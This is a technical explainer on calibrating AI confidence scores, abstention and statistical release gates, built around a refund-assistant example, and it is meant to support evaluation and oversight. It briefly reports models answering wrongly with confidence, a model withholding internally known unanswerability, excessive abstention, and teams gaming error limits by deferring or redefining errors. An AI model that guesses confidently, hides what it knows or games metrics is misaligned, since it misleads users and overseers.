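An ordinary classifier gives a probability for each possible answer. A language model writes text, so developers have to derive a confidence score. They mostly use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, or a separately trained predictor.

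A model writes in *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. A simple confidence score averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer. This measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. A correct answer that could be worded in many ways may score low, while a popular misconception scores high. Some services also withhold the probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found the probability fields empty on every call to the service they used.

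Developers can instead ask the model how sure it is. The model can state a number, or developers can show it its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true". Both methods rely on the model's judgement of its own work, which can share the mistakes in the answer. Unprompted expressions of doubt are an even weaker guide. Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, and two raters coded the wording of the answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without one, but hedges were so rare that the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

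Repeated sampling tests whether the model gives the same answer each time. OpenAI's paper on hallucination describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for a researcher's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Semantic entropy* measures this kind of disagreement. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The method requires several answers per question and misses errors the model makes consistently, as in Saketos and colleagues' medical tests.

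A trained predictor, or *probe*, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. Developers train it on answers they have marked right or wrong. It can detect information that the model's text leaves out. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state this. A probe adds little computation per answer, but it needs marked examples and learns patterns specific to one model and one range of questions.

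The method used to score confidence makes a large difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They withheld the answers with the lowest scores and measured what share of those were wrong. The share was 59% when the scores came from token probabilities, meaning about two in five withheld answers were right, and 85% when they came from semantic entropy.

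### Correcting the scores

*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct confidence scores that are too high or too low overall. A model computes a raw value z for each option and converts them into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T). The temperature T is normally 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together, making the model less confident. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of checked cases. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most likely. If there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a refund, it doesn't change the ranking of cases either.

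A temperature of 1.48 lowers the assistant's score of 0.95 to 0.88, which matches the true success rate for those requests. But it also lowers 0.99 to 0.957 for requests that succeed 98.5% of the time, and 0.60 to 0.57 for requests that succeed 70% of the time. As a result, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.020 to 0.047. A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence at some scores and underconfidence at others. With enough checked cases, the retailer could instead replace each score with the success rate of the checked cases in its group.

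Developers can also improve calibration during training with *label smoothing*, which sets the target probability for the correct option slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over all the options. Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* on a small model that makes routine choices for AI agents. Accuracy hardly changed, at 82.4% with smoothing and 82.3% without, but ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.094. Without smoothing, the scores were so close to 1 that the threshold had to go up to 0.998.

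### Scoring rules that reward guessing

A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure identifies some of the cases that should go to a human. Most tests discourage this by giving no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. OpenAI examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess.

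OpenAI's paper proposes instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and telling it that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. At the retailer's 92% threshold it is 11.5, which matches the refund costs because, compared with deferring, a right decision by the assistant saves 8 and a wrong one loses 92, or 11.5 times as much.

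Testers can also use this to check calibration without confidence scores. They can set different thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. The paper calls this *behavioural calibration*.

The proposal addresses guessing, but models would still make mistakes. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, even from error-free training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The model can avoid these errors only by abstaining, so the organisation still has to decide who answers those questions.

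### Whether models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or concern events after the model's training. The study measured how often each model abstained when it should have.

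Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy most. Models with this training often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The test covered models such as GPT-4o and o1, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it did show that a model can become more accurate without getting better at abstaining.

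Abstaining often doesn't prove that a model has good judgement either. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. Six older open models invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases, but when asked whether the concept existed, they answered that it did in only 16.2%. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

Missing information remained a problem in 2026. Sadi and colleagues asked each question with and without its key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones, but their wrong answers contained hedges about as often in both cases. A refund assistant could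 fail in the same way when a customer with three orders complains about "the order". The researchers switched reasoning off or kept it at its lowest setting, which may have made the models less likely to ask for clarification.

The newest models have improved on tests that penalise wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, has about 6,000 questions and gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis put the best score at 33 in April 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43.

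Despite these gains, the models don't always abstain when they lack the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, and its index of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and abstained on about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis calls this share the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on almost every question. The lowest rate in its autumn results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the model answered 45% correctly, about 5% of the answers it gave would be wrong. This would be a large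 improvement, but the claim comes from a small news site and needs confirmation.

Models may also become too cautious. *FinCutBench* (2026) has 1,800 multiple-choice questions on financial events from January to September 2026, many of them probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model answered the questions three times with a forced choice among four answers and three times with "I don't know" as a further option.

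| Model | Right when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's few answers were nearly always right, but it abstained on many questions that it got right when it had to choose. Whether this is a fault depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the retailer's penalty of 11.5, Astra would earn about 3 points per 100 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol would lose about 26. With a penalty of 1, Sol would earn about 6 points and Astra between 3 and 4, and Astra would do better still by answering every question. These results don't show how either model behaves without "I don't know" as an option.

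### Training models to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *TruthRL*, one such method, gives the model 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It works, but Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model had become better at deciding when to abstain or just better at answering. Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong ones, so they compared methods at the same coverage. At coverage c, the selective error rate equals

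r/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

where r is the original model's error rate without abstention, D is the share of abstentions on questions it would have got wrong, and G is the net share of answers that the training corrected. For the refund assistant, r is 8.1%, c is 70%, D is 20% and G is 0, which gives the familiar 3%.

TruthRL's value for D averaged 84.3%, almost the same as the 84.6% that the untrained models reached with a threshold on semantic entropy. Its advantage over them came from G, because the training had also improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a threshold on a probe's score. Averaged over 27 comparisons, this method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. That improvement came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was lower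 by an average of 0.3 points.

For a deployment, the more important difference is that a separate score gives the organisation more control over when the model abstains. If abstaining earns a reward of a, a model trained with TruthRL should answer when its confidence is above (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In practice, coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine tests. An organisation that uses a separate score can change the threshold the same day if reviews become more expensive. With a learned abstention policy, it may have to retrain the model and still not get the coverage it wants.

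### Agents and long tasks

Small errors add up when an agent carries out a task in many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time. For the task to reach the retailer's 92%, each step would have to succeed 99.6% of the time.

Overconfidence also adds up across steps. If an agent reports 99% confidence at each step of a 20-step task but the true rate is 98%, it would predict an 82% chance of completing the task, which is 15 points too high. This assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. If all the failures fell on the same few tasks, 98% of tasks would succeed. Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives too low an estimate when errors cluster like this, so an organisation has to check an agent's confidence against the outcomes of whole tasks. Agents probably differ in this respect,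 since two with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits.

Using confidence scores at single steps can still prevent many failures. In Li and colleagues' system, a small model chooses among listed options, such as which room to search next, and passes the decision to a large model when its confidence is below a threshold. On 134 simulated household tasks, the success rate was 96.3% when the large model made all these choices, 95.5% with the combined system, and 40.3% when the small model made them all. On customer-service tasks, removing the threshold made no difference. The household tasks involved long searches, where one wrong choice could spoil later steps.

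### When the model or the work changes

The same confidence score can mean very different things from two different models. Talukder and Haque looked for the threshold at which each of their six gates would interrupt at no more than 2% of the pauses where no hint was needed.

| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 |
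| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 |

If a developer replaced Gemma-3-1B with Llama-3.2-1B and kept the threshold of 0.355, false alarms would rise to about 10%, five times the limit. The reverse swap would make the assistant miss many moments when a hint would be useful. In the worst case, keeping another model's threshold lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, by 28 points. A language model wrote the dialogues and marked where hints belonged, so the exact thresholds are of little use outside this test, but the mismatch between models is a more general problem.

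Further training of the same model can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained their models for accuracy, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but several confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes still worked well because the researchers refitted them to each trained model. A retailer that installs a more accurate version of its assistant should therefore test it on requests with known outcomes, draw a new reliability diagram and choose a new threshold before letting the assistant act.

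A new kind of task needs the same check, even if the model doesn't change. Li and colleagues used one threshold, 0.918, for several kinds of task. In customer service it was too strict. The small model made only 40% of the choices it could have made, and the large model agreed with all of them. In online shopping the small model made 55% of the choices, and the large model agreed with only 80% of those. Fitting the threshold separately for each kind of task solved this, and 20 trial runs were enough. With only 5 runs, the share of shopping choices left to the small model ranged from 19% to 75%, depending on which runs the researchers used.

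## Setting thresholds and release gates from limited data

Suppose the retailer will release the assistant only if at most 5% of its unaided decisions are wrong. Reviewers check 100 of them and find 3 errors. The observed rate of 3% is under the limit, but a system that gets 6% wrong would make 3 or fewer errors in one sample out of seven. To allow for luck, the retailer can compare the limit with an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the test results.

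### How many cases to check

For k errors in n checked decisions, the 95% one-sided bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

For 3 errors in 100 decisions, the bound is 7.6%, so the assistant fails. For 12 errors in 400, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is 4.8%, so it passes. A 13th error would raise the bound to 5.1%, so the retailer's gate, which requires 400 checked decisions, allows at most 12 errors.

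A small test also holds back many good systems. The table shows how often an assistant would pass if its true error rate were 3% or 2%.

| Decisions checked | Most errors allowed | Passes if the true rate is 3% | Passes if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 19% | 40% |
| 400 | 12 | 58% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | Over 99% |

At the 500-request stage with 70% coverage, the assistant makes 350 unaided decisions a week, so checking 1,000 takes about three weeks. The retailer should fix the number of decisions to check before it starts. If it recalculates the bound every day and releases the assistant the first time it passes, the chance of releasing a bad system rises above 5%.

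The calculation treats each decision as separate evidence. Suppose the 400 decisions are really 100 groups of four nearly identical claims, and the assistant always gets a whole group right or wrong. Then 12 errors amount to 3 failures in 100, and the bound goes back up to 7.6%.

Repeated runs on the same questions cause a similar problem. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent at an online marketplace 50 business questions, three times with each of two underlying models. The 150 runs per model still cover only 50 questions. The repeats were useful, though, because they showed that the more capable model used different data tables or interpreted the query differently from one run to the next on 41 of the 50 questions.

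When a test finds no errors, the calculation is simpler. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives a bound on p of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises it from 1% to 1.6%. The retailer would need almost nine weeks to run 3,000 trials, and even if none failed, the result would still be compatible with up to 7 wrong decisions a week at full scale.

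### The miles a driverless car would need

The rule of three shows why developers can't prove by test-driving alone that a car rarely kills anyone. In 2013, 32,028 people died on US roads, where people drive about 3 trillion miles a year, according to Fortune (2016). That is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, used a rate of 1.09. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than a human driver. The rule of three gives this distance as 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover it.

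Showing that the car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. The developer has to drive far enough for the upper bound on the car's death rate to fall below the human rate. For a car whose true death rate is 20% lower, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites the RAND study's figure of 4.97 billion miles, over which about 43 deaths would be expected. The same 100 cars would need more than 220 years to drive that far.

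In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even 10 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

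Including evidence from before the road tests doesn't necessarily reduce the miles required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* repeats the calculation with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with prior beliefs about the car. With 43 deaths, a conservative Bayesian method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. All the methods still require too many miles to be practical.

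Milder failures are easier to measure because they are more common. Fortune's figure of 2.29 million injuries in 2013 is about 76 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a car would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to bound its injury rate at that level. But a car that rarely causes injuries could still be unusually likely to kill someone when it fails. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) also points out that a developer can easily accumulate miles on empty roads, where other road users never challenge the car's driving. Those miles lower the calculated bound without showing how the car will behave in traffic.

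### Choosing a deferral threshold from the same sample

So far, the retailer has tested a threshold it chose in advance. If it instead tries several thresholds on the checked decisions and keeps the one that looks best, the winner may owe its low error rate to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that allows for this, called *selection with guaranteed risk*. With 1,000 checked decisions and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

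1. Sort the decisions by confidence score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors above that threshold and calculate the upper bound on the selective error rate. Because the search takes about log₂ 1,000 steps, or 10, divide the permitted 5% chance of a false result by 10 and use a 99.5% bound.
3. If the bound is within the limit, try a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.
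4. After 10 steps, keep the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound was within the limit.

The 1,000 decisions used earlier to check the assistant's calibration give these results:

| Lowest score handled alone | Decisions | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% bound | 99.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.85 | 900 | 51 | 5.7% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
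| 0.60 | 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.6% |

A retailer that had already chosen the 0.92 threshold could use the 95% bound of 4.3% and let the assistant handle 70% of requests. If it had searched for the threshold, it would have to use the 99.5% bound of 5.1%, and coverage would fall to 60%. With 2,000 checked decisions and the same error rates, the stricter bound would fall to about 4.4% and coverage would return to 70%. The extra 1,000 checks would cost 6,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the procedure on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At almost 60% coverage, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability, counting the model as correct if any of its top five answers was right.

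*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of that name, offers a different guarantee. The retailer gives each checked case a loss of 1 if the assistant would act alone and be wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can never increase this loss, which the method requires. The retailer then picks the lowest threshold for which

(number of errors + 1) / (number of checked cases + 1) ≤ 5%.

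This is 22/1,001, or 2.2%, at a threshold of 0.95 and 52/1,001, or 5.2%, at 0.85. The method therefore sets the threshold at 0.95, which gives 70% coverage.

The two procedures limit different error rates. Selection with guaranteed risk limits the error rate among the cases the assistant handles alone. If the retailer repeated the procedure on many samples of checked decisions, at least 95% of the chosen thresholds would meet the limit. Conformal risk control, in the form used here, limits unaided errors as a share of all requests, including deferred ones. It keeps this share at or below 5% on average over many samples, so the share may exceed 5% with the threshold chosen from any one sample.

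Both guarantees are also averages over cases. At 70% coverage the assistant gets 3% of its unaided decisions wrong, but it gets 12% wrong among requests scored 0.95. A type of customer whose requests often receive that score would face a much higher error rate than the guarantee suggests. To protect such a group, the retailer has to test the assistant separately on that group's requests, with enough cases to calculate a bound on the error rate.

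Both procedures assume that future cases resemble the checked ones. For conformal methods, the exact condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the checked cases and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order. A sample from October would not meet this condition if fraudulent claims increased before Christmas.

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses a conformal method to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave should ask which one if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The researchers use tasks with known correct actions to set a cutoff, so that the remaining options include the correct one in a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%. The robot acts if one option remains and asks if several do. The guarantee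 covers whole tasks and assumes that the person answers correctly and that new tasks resemble the earlier ones.

A robot can reach its target success rate and still ask too many questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) addresses this by having the language model first look up earlier examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions. Combining this step with a conformal method reduced unnecessary questions and kept the statistical guarantee.

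### When a certificate is empty

An assistant that defers every request makes no unaided errors, so it meets any error limit without doing any work. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in computer security. Monitoring software raises alerts about suspicious network traffic, and an analyst has to identify the attack technique behind each one. Li used language models to identify the techniques automatically and a conformal method to decide which alerts to defer.

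The limit applied to wrong automated answers as a share of all alerts:

wrong automated answers / all alerts = coverage × selective error rate

In one test, a model handled only 9.9% of alerts alone and got 36.3% of those wrong. These errors made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is under the 5% limit, so the certificate was valid. But an analyst relying on the automated answers would have been misled more than a third of the time.

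Li proposes requiring a minimum coverage as well as an error limit. If at most 5% of all alerts may receive a wrong automated answer and coverage must be at least 80%, the selective error rate can't exceed 5/80, or 6.25%. At least 75% of alerts must then receive a correct automated answer. The procedure has four stages:

1. *Capacity check.* Run the model on alerts without known answers and find the highest coverage that any single threshold could give. If this is below the minimum, replace the model.
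2. *Calibration.* Use alerts with known answers to set the threshold for the error limit.
3. *Certification.* On separate alerts, calculate a lower confidence bound on coverage, which must reach the minimum. If it doesn't, check whether another threshold could meet both requirements. If none can, relax the error limit or replace the model.
4. *Deployment.* Let the system act on the alerts that pass the threshold, and send the rest to analysts with the likeliest techniques and their scores.

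For the third stage, Li subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) from the observed coverage, where m is the number of alerts and δ the permitted chance of a false result. If the retailer measured 70% coverage on 1,000 new requests and set δ at 5%, the lower bound on coverage would be 66%. With a 5% limit on unaided errors as a share of all requests, the selective error rate could still be as high as 7.6%. To keep that rate below 5%, the retailer would have to lower the limit to 3.3%.

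Li tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets with four error limits. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the error rate stayed within the limit in all five random splits of the data. With the 5% limit, the models on average identified 83.4% of alerts correctly without help. When Li also required at least 50% coverage, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset passed. For the other two, no threshold would have met both requirements.

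A looser error limit did not always increase automation. At a 20% limit, the share of correct automated answers fell to 74.5%. The system acts only when exactly one technique remains after the cutoff. The looser limit raised the cutoff so far that many alerts had none left, so the system deferred them.

Error rates stayed below the limit in all eight tests that applied the threshold to a different dataset, but in one the system gave correct automated answers to only 4.3% of alerts. Li's results come from tasks with two or three possible techniques, while the full catalogue has over 600, so coverage in a real security centre could be much lower.

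A team can meet an error limit without improving the model by deferring more cases or, as Li describes, by counting more answers as correct. If the retailer counts every justified refund as correct even when the amount is wrong, the reported error rate falls, but customers still receive the wrong amount. A release gate should therefore fix both the error limit and the definition of an error.

### Gates with three outcomes

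If a gate can only release or reject, weak evidence has to count as success or failure. In *AgentAssay*, a system passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200.

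*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) uses two thresholds for each metric, an outer minimum for any use and an inner minimum for scaling up without extra controls. The decision depends on the less favourable end of the confidence interval. If that end meets the inner threshold, the organisation can scale up the system. If it meets only the outer threshold, the system goes into use with restrictions or extra review, and with a deadline for reaching the inner threshold. If it misses the outer threshold, the system is rejected.

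The table applies both rules to the retailer, using one-sided 95% bounds at each end. AgentAssay's limit is a 5% error rate, and EnterpriseVal's thresholds are 5% and 8%.

| Errors found | Lower and upper bounds | AgentAssay | EnterpriseVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 400 | 1.7% and 4.8% | Pass | Scale up |
| 3 in 100 | 0.8% and 7.6% | Inconclusive | Release with restrictions |
| 8 in 100 | 4.0% and 14.0% | Inconclusive | Reject, but collect more data |
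| 32 in 400 | 5.9% and 10.6% | Fail | Reject |

The rules differ most when there is little evidence. AgentAssay fails a system only when the results show that it misses the requirement. EnterpriseVal rejects a system until the results show that it meets the minimum, which is safer when mistakes are serious. EnterpriseVal's rule also gives the retailer a useful next step after 3 errors in 100, which is to keep the assistant at 500 requests a week while reviewers check more of its decisions. AgentAssay lets whoever receives the inconclusive result decide what to do next.

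Ali and colleagues piloted EnterpriseVal at a bank, where two models drafted credit memos. One metric was the share of mandatory policy items that a checking step found. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, but the inner threshold required more than 80%, so the rule would allow it only with restrictions. However, they didn't record sample sizes or confidence intervals. If the 80% came from 100 items, the 95% interval would run from 71% to 87%, which includes both thresholds, so the bank would need more data. Ali and colleagues' formula requires about 196 items to distinguish between thresholds 5 points apart when the success rate is near 85%.

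*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate has a further outcome, "not evaluable". If the records needed to judge an answer are missing, the gate does not count the answer as a pass or a failure. A run is not evaluable if none of its answers can be judged. If only some evidence is missing, the run goes to a person unless another finding blocks it.

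This gate also compares a new version with the old one by estimating the probability that the new version's success rate is more than 3 points lower. In the stricter setting, the gate sends the new version to a person if that probability is at least 40% and blocks it if it is at least 80%. Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose success rate was 5 points lower. With 20 to 200 test cases, the gate released 22% to 35% of them. A simple comparison of observed success rates that allowed a 3-point drop released 29% to 42%.

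These rates are high because the gate releases a new version unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. With so few cases, the gate often misses a 5-point drop. By AgentAssay's formula, detecting the drop 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would take about 920 cases for each version. Testing agents on that scale may be too expensive. AgentAssay estimates that a complex run costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. It reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough. In one example, this cuts the expected number of trials for a good agent from about 109 to 52.

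### Several metrics at once

The retailer may set limits for wrong approvals, wrong refusals, privacy breaches and slow replies. EnterpriseVal requires a system to pass on every metric, so a fast reply can't make up for a privacy breach. This rule doesn't increase the risk of releasing a bad system. If the assistant's true rate of privacy breaches is over the limit, it can be released only if the privacy test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time with 95% bounds.

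But the rule holds back more good systems. If an assistant has a 94% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 69% chance of passing all six. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend gating only on metrics linked to serious harm. The retailer can also check more cases for each metric.

A developer who tries many versions and releases any that passes is more likely to release one that passed by chance. If 20 versions all have an error rate exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should test the chosen version again on new cases. AgentAssay has a similar problem with false alarms, because one failed scenario is enough to block a release. It uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence of a failure as the number of scenarios grows.

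A weighted average of the metrics can help an organisation choose between systems that have already passed, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights in the bank pilot, Llama 4 scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. When the weights favoured accurate use of sources, Gemini led 2.62 to 2.37. The organisation should choose the weights before it sees the results, as Ali and colleagues recommend.

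### Checking the graders

These calculations assume that the organisation knows which outputs are wrong. If the retailer's checkers are wrong in 2% of cases, as its reviewers are, they will miss a few real errors and mark many correct decisions as wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% would appear to have a rate of about 4.9% and would usually fail the gate. The retailer can correct most of the checkers' mistakes by having a second person review every decision marked wrong, which adds about 20 reviews for a sample of 400.

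Organisations often use a language model as the grader because it can check thousands of outputs cheaply. Zeloni and colleagues had two such graders judge whether the source documents supported each of 1,200 answers from 12 datasets. The cheaper one, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.603, not much better than guessing. Its replies were always in the right format and gave plausible explanations, so the problem could not be seen from its output.

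The stronger grader, GPT-4o, scored 0.783 overall, but its scores ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on expert questions. This variation is a good reason to test a grader on the organisation's own cases, although both models are now old and the reference labels came from other language models, which the benchmark's creators calibrated against human judgements. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 human-labelled examples before a grader can influence a release decision, and a new test whenever the grading model changes.

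Grading only the final answer can also miss errors in how the system reached it. In Kolli and colleagues' study, the more capable model gave complete, plausible answers in all 30 runs on finance questions, but records of its work showed that it had not used the required data table in 15 runs and had skipped a required analysis step in 27. Kolli and colleagues also let their graders answer "unknown". They exclude these cases from the success rate and report how many there were, so readers can tell when a high rate is based on a few easy cases.

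Human checks can correct an automated grader's overall error estimate. Suppose the grader marks 4% of 4,000 refund decisions as wrong. People check a random 400 of the 4,000 and find 24 errors, while the grader had marked 16 of those 400 as wrong. The grader's rate on this sample is 2 points too low, so the retailer raises the 4% estimate to 6%, which is over the limit. Ali and colleagues use this method, called *prediction-powered inference*. The correction removes the grader's bias, however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the human-checked sample is random. A more accurate grader makes the estimate more precise. If this one missed 10 real errors and raised 2 false alarms in the sample, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 670 human checks alone.

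People have to agree with each other before they can correct a grader. Ali and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If kappa is below 0.6, they rewrite the grading instructions and grade the outputs again.

### Predicting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests. If the assistant handles 7,000 requests a week on its own, that failure would happen about 36 times a year. Even 10,000 tests would miss it 37% of the time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proves a general version of this. If a car has an accident with probability p, testing it on 1/p cases will often fail to distinguish it from a car that never has accidents.

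If the retailer knows where serious failures are likely, it can test those cases separately. Suppose claims for very expensive goods make up 1% of requests. A random sample of 400 requests would contain about four of them. If the retailer instead checks 300 such claims and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on their error rate. When it calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight these claims by their 1% share of requests, or they would count too much. This approach doesn't find failures the retailer didn't anticipate.

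*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates rare risks from the test cases that come closest to failing. A model may almost never give dangerous instructions, but some questions are much more likely than others to produce them. The researchers estimated this probability for each question in a small test, even if the model never gave a dangerous answer. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, and extended the pattern to much larger numbers of questions. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the test contained. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

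This gives a developer more information than the rule of three, which treats every test without a failure alike. If the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a one in a million chance of a dangerous answer, the developer has less reason to worry than if the chance is one in 50. But the forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the test and on real users asking similar questions. People trying to make the model fail will ask different ones.

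## Making human review work

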